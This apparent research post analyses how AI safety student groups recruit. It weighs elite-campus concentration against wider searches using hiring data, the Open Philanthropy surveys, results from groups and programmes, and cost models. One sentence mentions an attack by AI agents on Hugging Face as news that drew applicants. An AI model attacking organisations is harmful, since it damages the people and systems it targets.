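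Many students were also afraid of having no plan, and a consulting firm offered them training, a salary and a couple of years to decide what to do next. Most didn't expect to stay. In Harvard's 2014 survey of graduating students, about 31% were going into finance or consulting, but only 6% hoped to be in either field ten years later.

AI safety groups still face this competition. *After Harvard* (Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents from Harvard's class of 2026 were going straight to work. Of these, nearly a fifth were entering finance, 17% consulting and 15% technology, which together amount to about a third of all respondents. More than half of those entering finance or consulting gave salary or prestige as their main reason, compared with 13% of other graduates. About 86% of the future consultants expected to earn over $90,000 in their first year.

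Finance is less dominant at Princeton than at Harvard. The Daily Princetonian's *After Princeton* (2026) found that 17.8% of the class of 2026 planned on graduate school or academia and 9.2% on finance. Harvard's figure for finance is a share of only the students going straight to work. As a share of the whole class, it was about 12%, which is closer to Princeton's.

Worry about AI may be making the usual careers less attractive. About one in five of Harvard's graduating students had changed their plans because of AI, and around 70% of those going into consulting thought AI would reduce their job prospects. A group that can offer paid, structured work may find such students easier to recruit than a few years ago, though students who worry about losing a consulting job to AI don't necessarily worry about human extinction.

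### Employers return to fewer campuses

For some years, employers seemed to be moving away from target schools. In 2016 Goldman Sachs stopped holding first-round interviews at elite universities and asked all applicants to record a video interview instead. Weinstein's model predicts such a shift, since cheaper screening makes it worthwhile to consider students from more places. During the labour shortage of the pandemic, many companies adopted the slogan "talent is everywhere".

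Some employers that had widened their recruiting have since narrowed it again. *‘Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA’ in hiring* (Angelo, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 150 companies by the research firm Veris Insights, in which 26% recruited from a short list of universities, up from 17% in 2022. Most of the others accepted applications from elsewhere but still concentrated on target schools. GE Appliances used to visit 45 to 50 universities a year and now visits 15. McKinsey is holding events at 20 universities and has removed the sentence "We hire people, not degrees" from its careers page.

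Recruiters told Angelo that visiting many campuses is expensive and that diversity has become a lower priority. They also said applicants now use AI to write résumés so similar that some recruiters rely on the university's name instead. Weinstein had expected machine learning to make screening cheaper and so widen recruitment. If AI has instead made applications harder to tell apart, Weinstein's model predicts that firms will return to the most selective campuses.

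The retreat from target-school recruiting is far from complete. NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2025) lists skills-based hiring among the trends reshaping entry-level jobs. Employers who hire this way assess what applicants can do instead of relying on their degrees. But employers planned to hire only 1.6% more graduates than the year before. When companies have few places to fill, a short list of universities may supply all the recruits they need, even if it leaves out many equally good people.

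### How far the comparison holds

AI safety organisers have limited time, so they have the same reason as consulting firms to prefer campuses with many strong candidates. The firms' experience also suggests that a cheaper and more reliable first test would make it practical to consider far more students from other universities.

AI safety groups have to do more persuading than consulting firms. Binder and colleagues found that consulting firms also create much of the demand for their jobs, but the firms do this with money, status and a familiar career path. A new consultant doesn't have to believe that consulting is important, and may plan to leave after two years. An AI safety group usually needs its recruits to accept an argument about a distant danger and to keep working on the problem when a better-paid job comes along. An AI safety group could therefore recruit poorly at a university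 full of able students where McKinsey recruits very well, if the students most willing to change their plans are somewhere else.

Firms and AI safety recruiters may also want different kinds of talent. In Weinstein's model, all able applicants are equally productive, so a firm stops looking once it finds one. This reasonably describes a bank hiring dozens of junior analysts. But if one alignment researcher might achieve a hundred times as much as another competent one, stopping at the first competent person would be a serious mistake. It could then be worth spending much more on screening, including at universities that a bank would sensibly ignore.

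## What have university groups at selective universities achieved?

A student group's achievements are hard to measure because someone has to find out, often years later, what its members went on to do and whether the group made any difference. The best-known attempt is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020, before most AI safety groups existed. CEA's claim that four universities produced 40–55% of the impact of all groups comes from this survey.

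### How the 2020 survey worked

Open Philanthropy surveyed people to learn what had led them into the work it considered most important for the long-term future, mainly on AI, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement. It asked well-connected advisers in these fields to suggest people likely to have especially valuable careers, and invited 242 people. It paid 217 of them $200 each to complete a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018, according to Rose in *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first in a series of posts about the results.

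The questionnaire listed 34 possible influences, including organisations, books, websites and local groups, and asked how much each had affected the respondent's positive impact. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into "impact points", giving an influence one point for each person it had slightly helped, three for each person it had helped and ten for each person it had helped a lot. It subtracted the same numbers for the corresponding "hindered" ratings. When someone gave an influence two ratings, Open Philanthropy averaged them, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together came to one point.

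Open Philanthropy also calculated a weighted version, multiplying each person's points by a weight, its best guess at the value of their career. A group that helped someone a lot earned 1,000 weighted points if that person's weight was 100, and 200 if it was 20. Most weights were below 100 but a few were much larger, so a handful of people could noticeably change the weighted results. Open Philanthropy stressed that the weights were guesses, and that people who had been doing this work for longer tended to get higher ones.

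### The leading universities' share

Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with a local group, and they mentioned 66 different groups. Open Philanthropy divided the groups' points as follows.

| Groups | Share of points, unweighted | Share of points, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard only | 44% | 53% |

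The top 15 came from averaging two world rankings. They didn't include Berkeley, which would have raised the weighted share from 61% to 65%.

These are shares of only the points that went to groups. The questionnaire treated local groups as one influence, and no single influence got more than 10% of all impact points, so the groups at the four universities earned at most about 5% of the total. Groups ranked first or tied for first on the weighted measures when respondents named their most important influences without a list, but fourth or seventh when they chose from one. Open Philanthropy was more suspicious of the answers chosen from a list, because people asked whether an organisation helped them may instead answer whether they like it.

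Open Philanthropy found that 61% of its respondents had attended a top-15 university at some point, and 44% had done so as undergraduates. In the 2019 EA Survey, which wasn't limited to people the funder had selected, only about 15% had been undergraduates at one. People with very promising careers may be that much more likely to come from these universities. But Open Philanthropy's advisers may also have been more likely to know people from these universities, or to think highly of them. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

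Where respondents studied explains part of the leading groups' share, but not all of it. About 61% of respondents had attended a top-15 university. If each university group's points came from people who had studied at that university, these respondents supplied 56% of all group points and the remaining respondents supplied 8%, which means top-15 attendees supplied about four and a half times as many points per person. Groups at the leading universities may have been better, or many of the other respondents may have attended universities that had no group.

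Weighting raised the top-15 groups' share by only about a tenth, from 56% to 61%, but nearly doubled the share of other university groups, from 8% to 15%. Berkeley accounted for four of those 15 percentage points. The groups outside the top 15 had helped fewer respondents, but Open Philanthropy apparently valued those respondents' careers highly. With so few people involved, one or two heavily weighted respondents could have produced this result.

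MIT's share of survey respondents is also hard to credit to its student groups. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge. Because Oxford and Cambridge each have nearly three times as many undergraduates, MIT students were about twice as likely as theirs to end up in the survey. Yet Rose named MIT and Princeton as places where groups might have had much more impact than they did. Some MIT students may have gone to Harvard's groups nearby, but many probably came to this work through friends, reading or a job.

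### Who ran the groups, and who is missing

The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard were much older than some other top-university groups, which started in 2016 or later. Even if all the groups had been equally good, the oldest would have received the most points.

A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they said had helped them. Running a group may well have deepened their commitment, but people who start one are already committed. When CEA advertised its Campus Specialist jobs by listing former organisers who now had impressive careers, one reader objected that CEA had ignored how many people had organised groups, since a large share of committed effective altruists had done so at some point. The reader had also organised one and thought it had hardly helped their career. CEA accepted that it should have been more careful.

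The survey's most serious problem is that it has no comparison group. Rose described it as mainly data about success stories. It includes almost nobody who attended a group and lost interest, and nobody whom a group put off completely. Open Philanthropy asked respondents to compare their lives with those of siblings or classmates with similar abilities, and to consider whether something else would have had the same effect. But few people can say with much confidence what they would have done if they hadn't attended a group.

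### Later surveys

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, again of a few hundred people at most. Asya Bergal writes that respondents to the two surveys included staff at AI companies and technical and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start new groups, the 2023 survey found that university groups were the most common single influence on people's careers.

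This suggests that groups didn't become less important after 2020, but even the most common influence may have affected only a minority. In the 2020 survey, fewer than 8% of respondents listed the third most common influence among the four things that had mattered most to them. The same funder ran both surveys, so the second probably shares some of the first one's biases.

People may be entering the field differently now. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its part-time research programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants said they had become interested because of recent events, such as Anthropic's Mythos model or an attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. Kairos thought many of the extra applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones had also grown. If students are already learning from the news that AI is dangerous, groups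 will have less persuading to do and may contribute most by helping interested students find research projects and jobs.

### Results from AI safety groups

The AI safety groups at the most famous universities have good reputations but few published results. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative calls the groups at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley some of the field's strongest sources of talent, and says the best students often go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. 80,000 Hours cites Harvard's group as an example of one that can send many more students into AI safety, but says such groups can also collapse if their organisers are weak. Neither source gives a number of recruits, and figures for Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge are just as hard to find.

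The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, at a public university that was never on CEA's lists, has the best published record. It reports that more than 15 of its members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety in 2025–26, which it considers an exceptional year. They went to places such as MATS, the Horizon fellowship, Anthropic's fellowship and the Georgia House of Representatives. The group also published admissions figures for its introductory courses.

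| Course | Applied | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 |
| Technical, spring | 88 | 68 |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 |
| Policy, spring | 27 | 21 |

About 169 people started a course, of whom 70 were undergraduates and 27 weren't students. Roughly half of the technical participants and 85% of the policy participants finished, about 100 people in total. Fifteen placements would be 9% of those who started or 15% of those who finished, although some of the 15 probably took the course in an earlier year.

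The group was open about what hadn't worked. Of about 40 people who joined its self-study groups for technical skills, two are still working with it. It expects only two of six research projects to produce something publishable. The previous year's report, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, estimated that fewer than 20% of course participants became engaged members, but that more than 90% of engaged members and organisers had taken the course. It called this high recall, meaning the course missed few of the right people. But the 90% covers only people who joined the group, so it doesn't account for able students who never applied.

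*Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, by Khire, yix and colleagues, also gives a reason to doubt how much of this success the group caused. Almost every member who completed a competitive fellowship, or who is likely to work in AI safety long term, had shown an early interest in the subject. Khire and colleagues take this as a reason to invest in keen students, but it could equally mean that those students would have found the field by themselves. In some cases, the group clearly had an effect. One organiser met a student at a dinner and recruited him to the team within a week, and the student is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI systems. One commenter credited the group with introducing them to the subject that became their full-time work.

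The retrospective gives no budget, so nobody can work out the cost per recruit. The Harvard and MIT groups' grants are public, but their results aren't. If either group had placed 15 people with its $585,000 share of their joint grant, each placement would have cost $39,000. That would be cheap if the person became a researcher because of the group, but expensive if they were about to apply anyway.

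### CEA's and Kairos's counts

In a footnote to its forecast that effective altruism groups would produce ten recruits a year per organiser, CEA wrote that top campuses were then producing around eight to ten. This estimate was also "not counterfactually adjusted", so if two in three of these people would have found similar careers anyway, a campus that produced nine a year added three.

A CEA manager wrote that one group was already planning to spend about $1 million a year, partly on online programmes for people elsewhere. With nine recruits a year, that is about $110,000 each, or $330,000 for each of the three who would not have been recruited without the group. CEA valued each recruit at about $8 million, so the spending would look worthwhile even at the higher figure. That conclusion depends much more on the $8 million valuation than on how many recruits the group added.

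CEA's current pilot at ten top universities has a deadline of June 2027. The early results, which CEA published in 2024, measured activity. Sign-ups for introductory courses had risen at most of the groups, nearly all had at least 20 sign-ups, and organisers rated the support 9.6. These results are still some way from CEA's target of 50 students finishing a course each year at every university, and they don't show how many students will change careers. CEA says it aims to match or exceed its best earlier groups, such as Stanford's in 2020 and Cambridge's in 2021.

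Kairos found that around 80 people who had taken part in its programmes since it started in 2024 were in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. It used an AI agent to search for every participant, then checked the results by hand. The total covers SPAR as well as the programme for group organisers, and isn't broken down by university. SPAR alone expects to accept more than 500 people in its latest round, so the 80 are probably a small fraction of all participants.

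Kairos believes that it caused a large fraction of these careers, because many of the 80 had no contact with other AI safety programmes and because it surveys participants before and after its programmes. But those who went only through Kairos might have joined another programme if Kairos hadn't existed, especially since SPAR is the largest research training programme in the field.

Kairos also reports that its most promising participants now start doing useful work in about five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. An organiser at the University of Chicago, commenting on Georgia Tech's earlier report, thought that beginners still needed at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research. The two estimates cover different students, since Kairos's includes only its strongest participants. Some of the speedup Kairos reports comes from people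 leaving university early, as three Chicago students had already done.

### A critic from Columbia

Banerjee (2023), in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, explained why he had resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group and left the movement. He thought groups like his had become factories for people who worried about AI, without teaching them to judge whether they should. Three months after joining, he himself had gone to a conference in San Francisco and then a retreat, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He came home convinced but later decided he had been duped.

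He then did something similar as an organiser. At the end of a course he taught, he asked the participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and workshops, although neither had any background in AI, and never followed up with the other three. A group run like this will have good records of the people it succeeded with and almost none of the rest.

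Banerjee also thought that organisers' pay was outrageously high and hadn't made him work harder. Most organisers he knew came from wealthy families, so he suggested paying only those who needed the money. The head of CEA's university groups team replied that the team had made payments opt-in and held back part of the money until organisers had done the work. But being paid as a student had let the team's head run a group instead of taking other part-time jobs. Pay may therefore make much more difference to a poor organiser's work than to a rich one's.

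Others largely accepted the complaint about persuasion. One pointed out that new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Another reader, who had worked on similarly intense workshops, said those had taught people how to think without pushing a particular cause, and was now much less keen to keep university recruitment as it was.

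Banerjee suspected that he had overestimated how persuasive organisers are. He thought the people who became most involved had mostly held compatible views before they arrived. If so, groups harm students' judgement less than he feared, and they also deserve less credit for students' careers.

### How a study could measure a group's effect

A group can make a difference by getting someone into the field sooner, even if they would have joined anyway. At the 20% discount rate that CEA used, starting a long career two years earlier is worth about 30% as much as adding a new career. But a recruit may displace someone else. If a fellowship has a fixed number of places, a Georgia Tech student who wins one takes it from another applicant, and the field gains only the difference between what the two would contribute.

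The simplest experiment would use a lottery. In autumn 2025 Georgia Tech's courses had 244 applicants for about 80 places, and the organisers later regretted turning down several very good ones. Such a group could admit its clear favourites, then choose at random among the applicants it was unsure about. A few years later, researchers would compare the careers of the applicants who won the lottery with the careers of those who lost.

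A study of whether the course leads borderline applicants into AI safety would need far more people than one campus could provide. Suppose 4% of borderline applicants would enter the field without the course and 8% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 550 people who take the course and 550 who don't. Kairos supports nearly 100 student groups, so it could reach that total with about eleven borderline applicants from each, though many groups may not have enough applicants to turn anyone away.

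A lottery measures the effect of a course, but a group also gives talks, introduces people to one another and makes the subject seem respectable. A funder could measure all of this by randomising where new groups start. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative could pair similar places among the 36 on its priority list, such as Duke with Vanderbilt or Pomona with Bowdoin. It could then toss a coin for each pair and search for founders at only one of the two for the first three years. Researchers should count every place the initiative searched, even if it found no founder, because places where a founder comes forward probably had more interested students to begin with.

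If universities without a search sent an average of two students each into the field and those with a search sent four, the totals would be about 36 and 72, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If a search raised the average only from two to three, the totals would be about 36 and 54, and the evidence for a real difference would be borderline.

Harvard and MIT already have groups, so a funder couldn't run this experiment there. It could instead randomise extra support, for example by giving an additional full-time organiser to half of the best-established groups each year. Periods when a group was inactive might also provide evidence. Stanford's effective altruism group was nearly inactive for a few years after 2016, and researchers could check whether fewer Stanford graduates from those years entered the field, compared with graduates of Harvard or Oxford. The result would be hard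 to interpret if the group had collapsed because fewer students were interested.

Tracking what participants do later is becoming easier. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database in which organisations pool information about applicants and participants who consent. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, organisations currently share this information through mismatched spreadsheets. A study should still count jobs and research rather than applications, because organisers encourage their members to apply.

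None of these experiments could directly test the heavy-tail argument. If one recruit in a hundred becomes an exceptional researcher, the 22 extra recruits found in a trial of 550 people would include, on average, only about 0.2 exceptional researchers. Experimenters could measure whether groups bring more people into the field, but they would have to judge the quality of those people from early work, which is an uncertain guide.

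## When does concentrating on a few campuses beat searching widely?

Until someone runs experiments on student groups, funders have to compare campuses with rough models. They can usually guess the best campus for one organiser, but placing the next is harder because the most promising campus already has one.

### A model of two campuses

In the research argument, a group's net value is N × p × d × V minus its cost, where N is the number of students the group reaches, p is the share of them above some bar of ability, d is the group's effect on those students' chance of entering the field, and V is the value of a career.

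Suppose there are two invented campuses. Campus A has 1,700 entrants a year, about as many as Harvard, and 20% of them (340) are above the bar. Campus B is a large state university with 9,000 entrants a year, of whom 3% (270) are above it. Suppose also that an organiser on either campus costs $100,000 a year and reaches every student above the bar, and that 2% of those students join because of the organiser.

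The first organiser would add 6.8 recruits a year at A and 5.4 at B, so A is the better choice. A second organiser at A would probably add fewer, because the first has already found the keenest students. If the second would add only half as many at A, or 3.4 a year, they should go to B instead.

Each recruit costs about $14,700 with the first organiser at A, $18,500 at B, and $29,400 with the second organiser at A. A funder who values a recruit in the millions should pay for all three organisers. The choice between A and B matters only when organisers or money run short.

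The answer also depends on how high the bar is. Suppose ability follows a bell curve with the same spread on both campuses, but the average is about one standard deviation higher at A.

| Bar | Above it at A | Above it at B | First organiser | Second organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,092 (64%) | 2,250 (25%) | B | B |
| Middle | 340 (20%) | 270 (3%) | A | B |
| High | 85 (5%) | 33 (0.4%) | A | A |

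Placing both organisers at A is the better choice once fewer than about 9% of its students are above the bar. Recruiters looking for the next great mathematician set the bar that high, but many AI safety employers do not. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, who start and run projects.

So far the organiser has met every able student, which is unrealistic at B. An organiser who met 500 students at random would meet 100 able ones at A and 15 at B. A second organiser at A would then add the equivalent of 50 able students, so both organisers would go to A even with the middle bar.

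B does better if organisers can find its able students without searching the whole campus. Readers of CEA's Campus Specialist announcement suggested approaching honours colleges, which are selective programmes inside large universities. One reader said Penn State's honours college had SAT scores similar to Princeton's and about half as many undergraduates. If half of B's 270 able students were among 500 entrants to an honours college, an organiser there would meet 135 of them, more than the 100 at A.

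### CEA's estimate of a recruit's value

CEA's claim that ten recruits are worth around $80 million is easy to check. At $2 million each, they add $20 million a year. With a 20% discount rate, $20 million a year from now is worth $16.7 million today, the same amount a year later is worth $13.9 million, and so on. Forty such years are worth

$20 million × (1 − 1.2^−40)/0.2 = $99.9 million

One more year's delay reduces this to $83 million, which is close to CEA's figure. CEA did mention that recruits would take some time to start their most valuable work. Three extra years would be more realistic for a first-year student who finishes a degree, and would give $58 million.

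The assumed forty-year career length has little effect on the total, because at this discount rate the first ten years supply 84% of the value. CEA's "several-fold" adjustment for people who would have joined anyway has a much larger effect. Dividing by three would reduce the total from $83 million to $28 million, and dividing by five would reduce it to $17 million.

The $2 million figure may also be too high for an average recruit. CEA took it from a rough 80,000 Hours estimate for someone in one of the most impactful roles, then applied it to all ten recruits. If three of the ten reached such roles and the other seven each added a tenth as much, the total would fall from $83 million to $31 million, or about $10 million after dividing by three.

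Even $10 million is a good return on a campus that costs $1 million a year. But this is an average, and a funder needs to know what the next million would add. One reader asked CEA whether spending millions on one campus would do more than supporting groups in ten countries. A CEA manager replied that the better comparison was with the least valuable thing the movement already paid for. That comparison can show that a campus is worth funding, but not that it should come before the ten countries if there aren't enough staff for both. Staff time mattered to CEA, which judged its programmes by how many highly engaged members they produced per full-time member of staff.

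### The top 1% or the top 0.1%?

In *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, Pinsent (2023) asked why effective altruists would look for the top 0.1% of people instead of the top 1% if this left them with a much smaller team. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that the answer depends on how much more the very best achieve. Many competent researchers can solve some problems by steady work, but other problems need a rare insight that the best researchers are far more likely to have. He thought median research in philosophy had very little value, and presumed that funders thought the same about AI safety.

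Pinsent accepted that tiny differences matter in football, where the best compete directly with one another, but doubted that they matter as much for researchers, grantmakers or operations staff. He thought that paying 25% above the going rate, and so employing fewer people, was a bad bargain.

The log-normal model of research output helps answer part of this question by comparing people in the top 0.1% on some signal of ability with people in the top 1%.

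| Field and signal | Average output of the top 0.1%, as a multiple of the top 1%'s |
|---|---|
| Output as unequal as in physics (σ = 0.87), fairly good signal (r = 0.5) | 1.4 |
| Very unequal output (σ = 2), fairly good signal (r = 0.5) | 2.0 |
| Very unequal output (σ = 2), perfect signal (r = 1) | 3.7 |

If paying 25% more did attract the top 0.1%, it would be worth doing in all three cases. But the top 0.1% contains a tenth as many people as the top 1% and produces between 14% and 37% as much in total. Chappell's argument is therefore stronger for an employer with a fixed number of posts, while Pinsent's is stronger for a recruiter who could find work for everyone in the top 1%.

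Nobody has measured which row of the table best describes AI safety. In a 2023 discussion, MATS staff found it plausible that one to five participants were responsible for most of a cohort's impact, and wanted to investigate.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller had taught a course on effective altruism to about 80 students at a large American state university, and he thought three to five of them could compete for research jobs in the movement. He concluded that a high bar was mostly justified, but he also thought Texas, with 41,000 undergraduates, might have more very bright students than Harvard, with 7,000. If the same share of Texas's undergraduates were as good as Miller's best students, Harvard would need about 22–37% of its own to match them in number. Students who choose a course on effective altruism are not typical, though, and Pinsent suspected that Miller was confusing general intelligence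 with an aptitude for the movement's ideas.

Another participant complained that Pinsent had combined several issues. A recruiter can insist on the top 0.1% and still look for them at state universities.

### Shortage of organisers

An organiser from outside the top universities later wrote about leaving effective altruism, and said CEA's focus on a few campuses had felt like favouritism. One critic objected to the reasoning behind that focus, which meant assessing recruits separately and considering only how much each would add. The critic thought a new group in Chile might be worth more than another at Harvard, even if its members were less qualified for existing jobs, because a more varied movement would think better about how to change the world.

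A CEA employee who had started a group in Chile gave a more practical reason to spread support, arguing that extra money soon stops helping at top universities because too few good organisers are available there. Another participant pointed out that spending far more at top universities makes sense only if returns there diminish extremely slowly.

The Harvard and MIT groups each received roughly forty times as much money as an average group in Kairos's network. If each doubling of a group's budget adds the same number of recruits per able student within reach, a funder should divide money in proportion to how many able students each organiser can reach. In the two-campus model, with the middle bar and organisers who meet students at random, A should then get less than seven times as much as B. A fortyfold gap would require a bar that only about one in 350 students at A and one in 14,000 at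 B could clear.

A funder who cares only about people that rare could defend the gap. Another defence is that small groups have no good use for more money until they have more organisers.

However, organisers can't always move between universities. CEA could send a Campus Specialist to any university on its list, but a student at Ohio State can't run Harvard's group. If that student didn't start a group, they would usually do something else at Ohio State, so a new group there takes only some of the funder's attention away from Harvard.

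### New campuses

Chin and Rodskog are betting that capable founders already exist at universities without an AI safety group. They think these students are deterred because founders have to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, and because those best suited to the work are often busy with other ambitious projects. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative offers to do some of the early organising, and asks for referrals even when a student seems unlikely to agree.

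New groups are cheap enough that they don't have to achieve much. A group that costs $14,000 a year could add one recruit every 24 years and still match the estimated $330,000 per added recruit at a campus that spends $1 million a year. If its recruits were worth only a fifth as much, it would need to add one every five years. These figures leave out the students' unpaid time and the cost of finding and mentoring them, which could easily exceed $14,000. Even so, the case for trying many new campuses is strong, as long as funders close the groups that don't work.

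Some countries have no university that clearly stands out. Readers of CEA's announcement said that no Australian university impresses people the way Harvard does, and that Germany is similar, apart from subjects such as mathematics at Bonn. If ten universities each have 200 able students, and a second organiser on any campus adds half as much as the first, all ten should get one organiser before any gets two. One reader thought such countries might deserve less outreach because their best students are spread out, but noted that Germany and Australia already seemed to have many effective altruists for their populations. An online course or a national workshop may suit these countries better than ten separate groups.

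A short international list of universities also sets a higher bar for some nationalities. It is much harder for a German student to attend Oxford or Harvard than a good German university. Someone who recruits only at Oxford and Harvard will therefore miss Germans who are better than many of the British and American students there.

### Courses, contests and research programmes

A programme can also accept applications from anywhere and judge people by their work.

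| Programme | Length | Numbers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's online courses | 25–40 hours | more than 10,000 alumni | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
| ML4Good bootcamps | about nine days | about 20 people each | – |
| SPAR, run by Kairos | part-time | 6,000 applicants for 500 or more places | about 80 people in core jobs, across all Kairos programmes |
| MATS | 12 weeks | about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers | 75% of pre-2026 alumni in the field |

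BlueDot, which runs the online courses, probably uses a broad definition of "impactful". A quarter of 10,000 alumni is 2,500 people, yet according to the same page, only a few thousand people worldwide are working to make AI go well.

MATS has the most selective process of the four. According to an unsigned analysis of admissions data from MATS (2026), a language model helped score applications for summer 2026, and about 600 people reached the final stage. For experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The formula gave no points for a university's name, although a prestigious degree may still have influenced how the model or a mentor assessed an application.

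MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) also tested how well earlier applications had predicted mentors' ratings of the people MATS admitted. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive rounds, equivalent to correlations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The analysis summarises this as "at most ~25%", although two of the three figures are higher. It also states that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%.

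One of the analysis's main recommendations is to drop or play down a standard coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) found that scores on the test predicted who got in. Among those admitted, scores correlated with mentors' ratings at −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The test could still be useful, because these correlations cover only people MATS had already selected. MATS could find out by admitting a few borderline applicants without regard to their coding scores.

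These programmes cost far more per person than a reading group. Fellows in summer 2026 got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing and meals, according to MATS's call for applications. For the winter 2027 round, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing. That is at least $43,200 per fellow before housing, staff and mentors' time, about three times what a small student group costs in a year. Many of the 75% of alumni who work in the field would have entered it anyway, since applicants for a safety fellowship are already interested in safety.

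Selective programmes can partly replace a famous degree. MATS (2026) describes a 2025 survey of its alumni in which 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their skills and 30 with strengthening their résumé. The respondents chose to take part, so they were probably more satisfied than most alumni. But if employers trust MATS as much as they trust MIT, a graduate of Ohio State has another way to show ability.

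The olympiad evidence shows that contests identify exceptional mathematicians more precisely than any of these programmes, but contests reach few people. Funding a few prizewinners can also be expensive. Pinsent pointed to the Atlas Fellowship, which gave high-school students $50,000 scholarships, each enough to fund three small university groups for a year.

Open programmes mostly reach people who have already heard of AI safety. ML4Good (2026), which runs short bootcamps, wants applicants who have taken a first step, such as joining a university group or a BlueDot course. University groups can also reach students who haven't. A student who has never thought about AI risk is unlikely to apply to MATS, but may go to a talk with free food. Open programmes can still be interested in elite universities. BlueDot describes one kind of student it wants for *Technical AI Safety* as "at a top university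 or recently graduated".

### If AI automates research soon

A student's later career is worth less to the field if AI systems will soon do the same research. A CEA employee told people considering the Campus Specialist job that outreach might not be worth doing for someone who expected transformative AI within five to ten years, but could still be worthwhile if it was 15 or 20 years away. Kairos once considered changing direction significantly for this reason, but became more confident in early-career recruits when its most promising participants began doing useful work sooner.

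Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades. In *Research acceleration*, published in September, OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June report from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence as 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The dates differ partly because they refer to different events. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and research could be automated long before that. OpenAI's date is also a company goal rather than a neutral prediction.

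Suppose a recruit adds $2 million a year until AI takes over the work, and nothing afterwards. At CEA's discount rate, the recruit's value today depends on when they start.

| AI takes over in | Recruit starts in six months | Recruit starts in three years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | $1.7 million | 0 |
| 2031 | $5.6 million | $1.9 million |
| 2036 | $8.2 million | $4.6 million |
| 2050 | $9.9 million | $6.2 million |

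A first-year student who plans to graduate before starting work loses far more from an early date than a graduate student who could start next spring. The table may overstate the loss, because a 20% discount rate may already allow for the chance that careers will be cut short. Safety work could also be worth much more than usual in the last few years before AI takes it over.

Short timelines favour established groups, since a new one needs time to find a founder and run its first course. Suppose recruits from campus A can start in six months, while those from a new group at B need a year longer. If AI takes over in 2031, the extra year reduces the value of B's recruits by 30%. B's 270 able students are then equivalent to about 190 at A, which is still more than the 170 that a second organiser at A would add. If AI takes over in two and a half years, they are equivalent to only about 123,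 and A should get both organisers. The two options are equally good if AI takes over in a little under four years. Someone who expects AI to take over sooner than that might do even better by recruiting graduate students or working engineers, who can start almost immediately.
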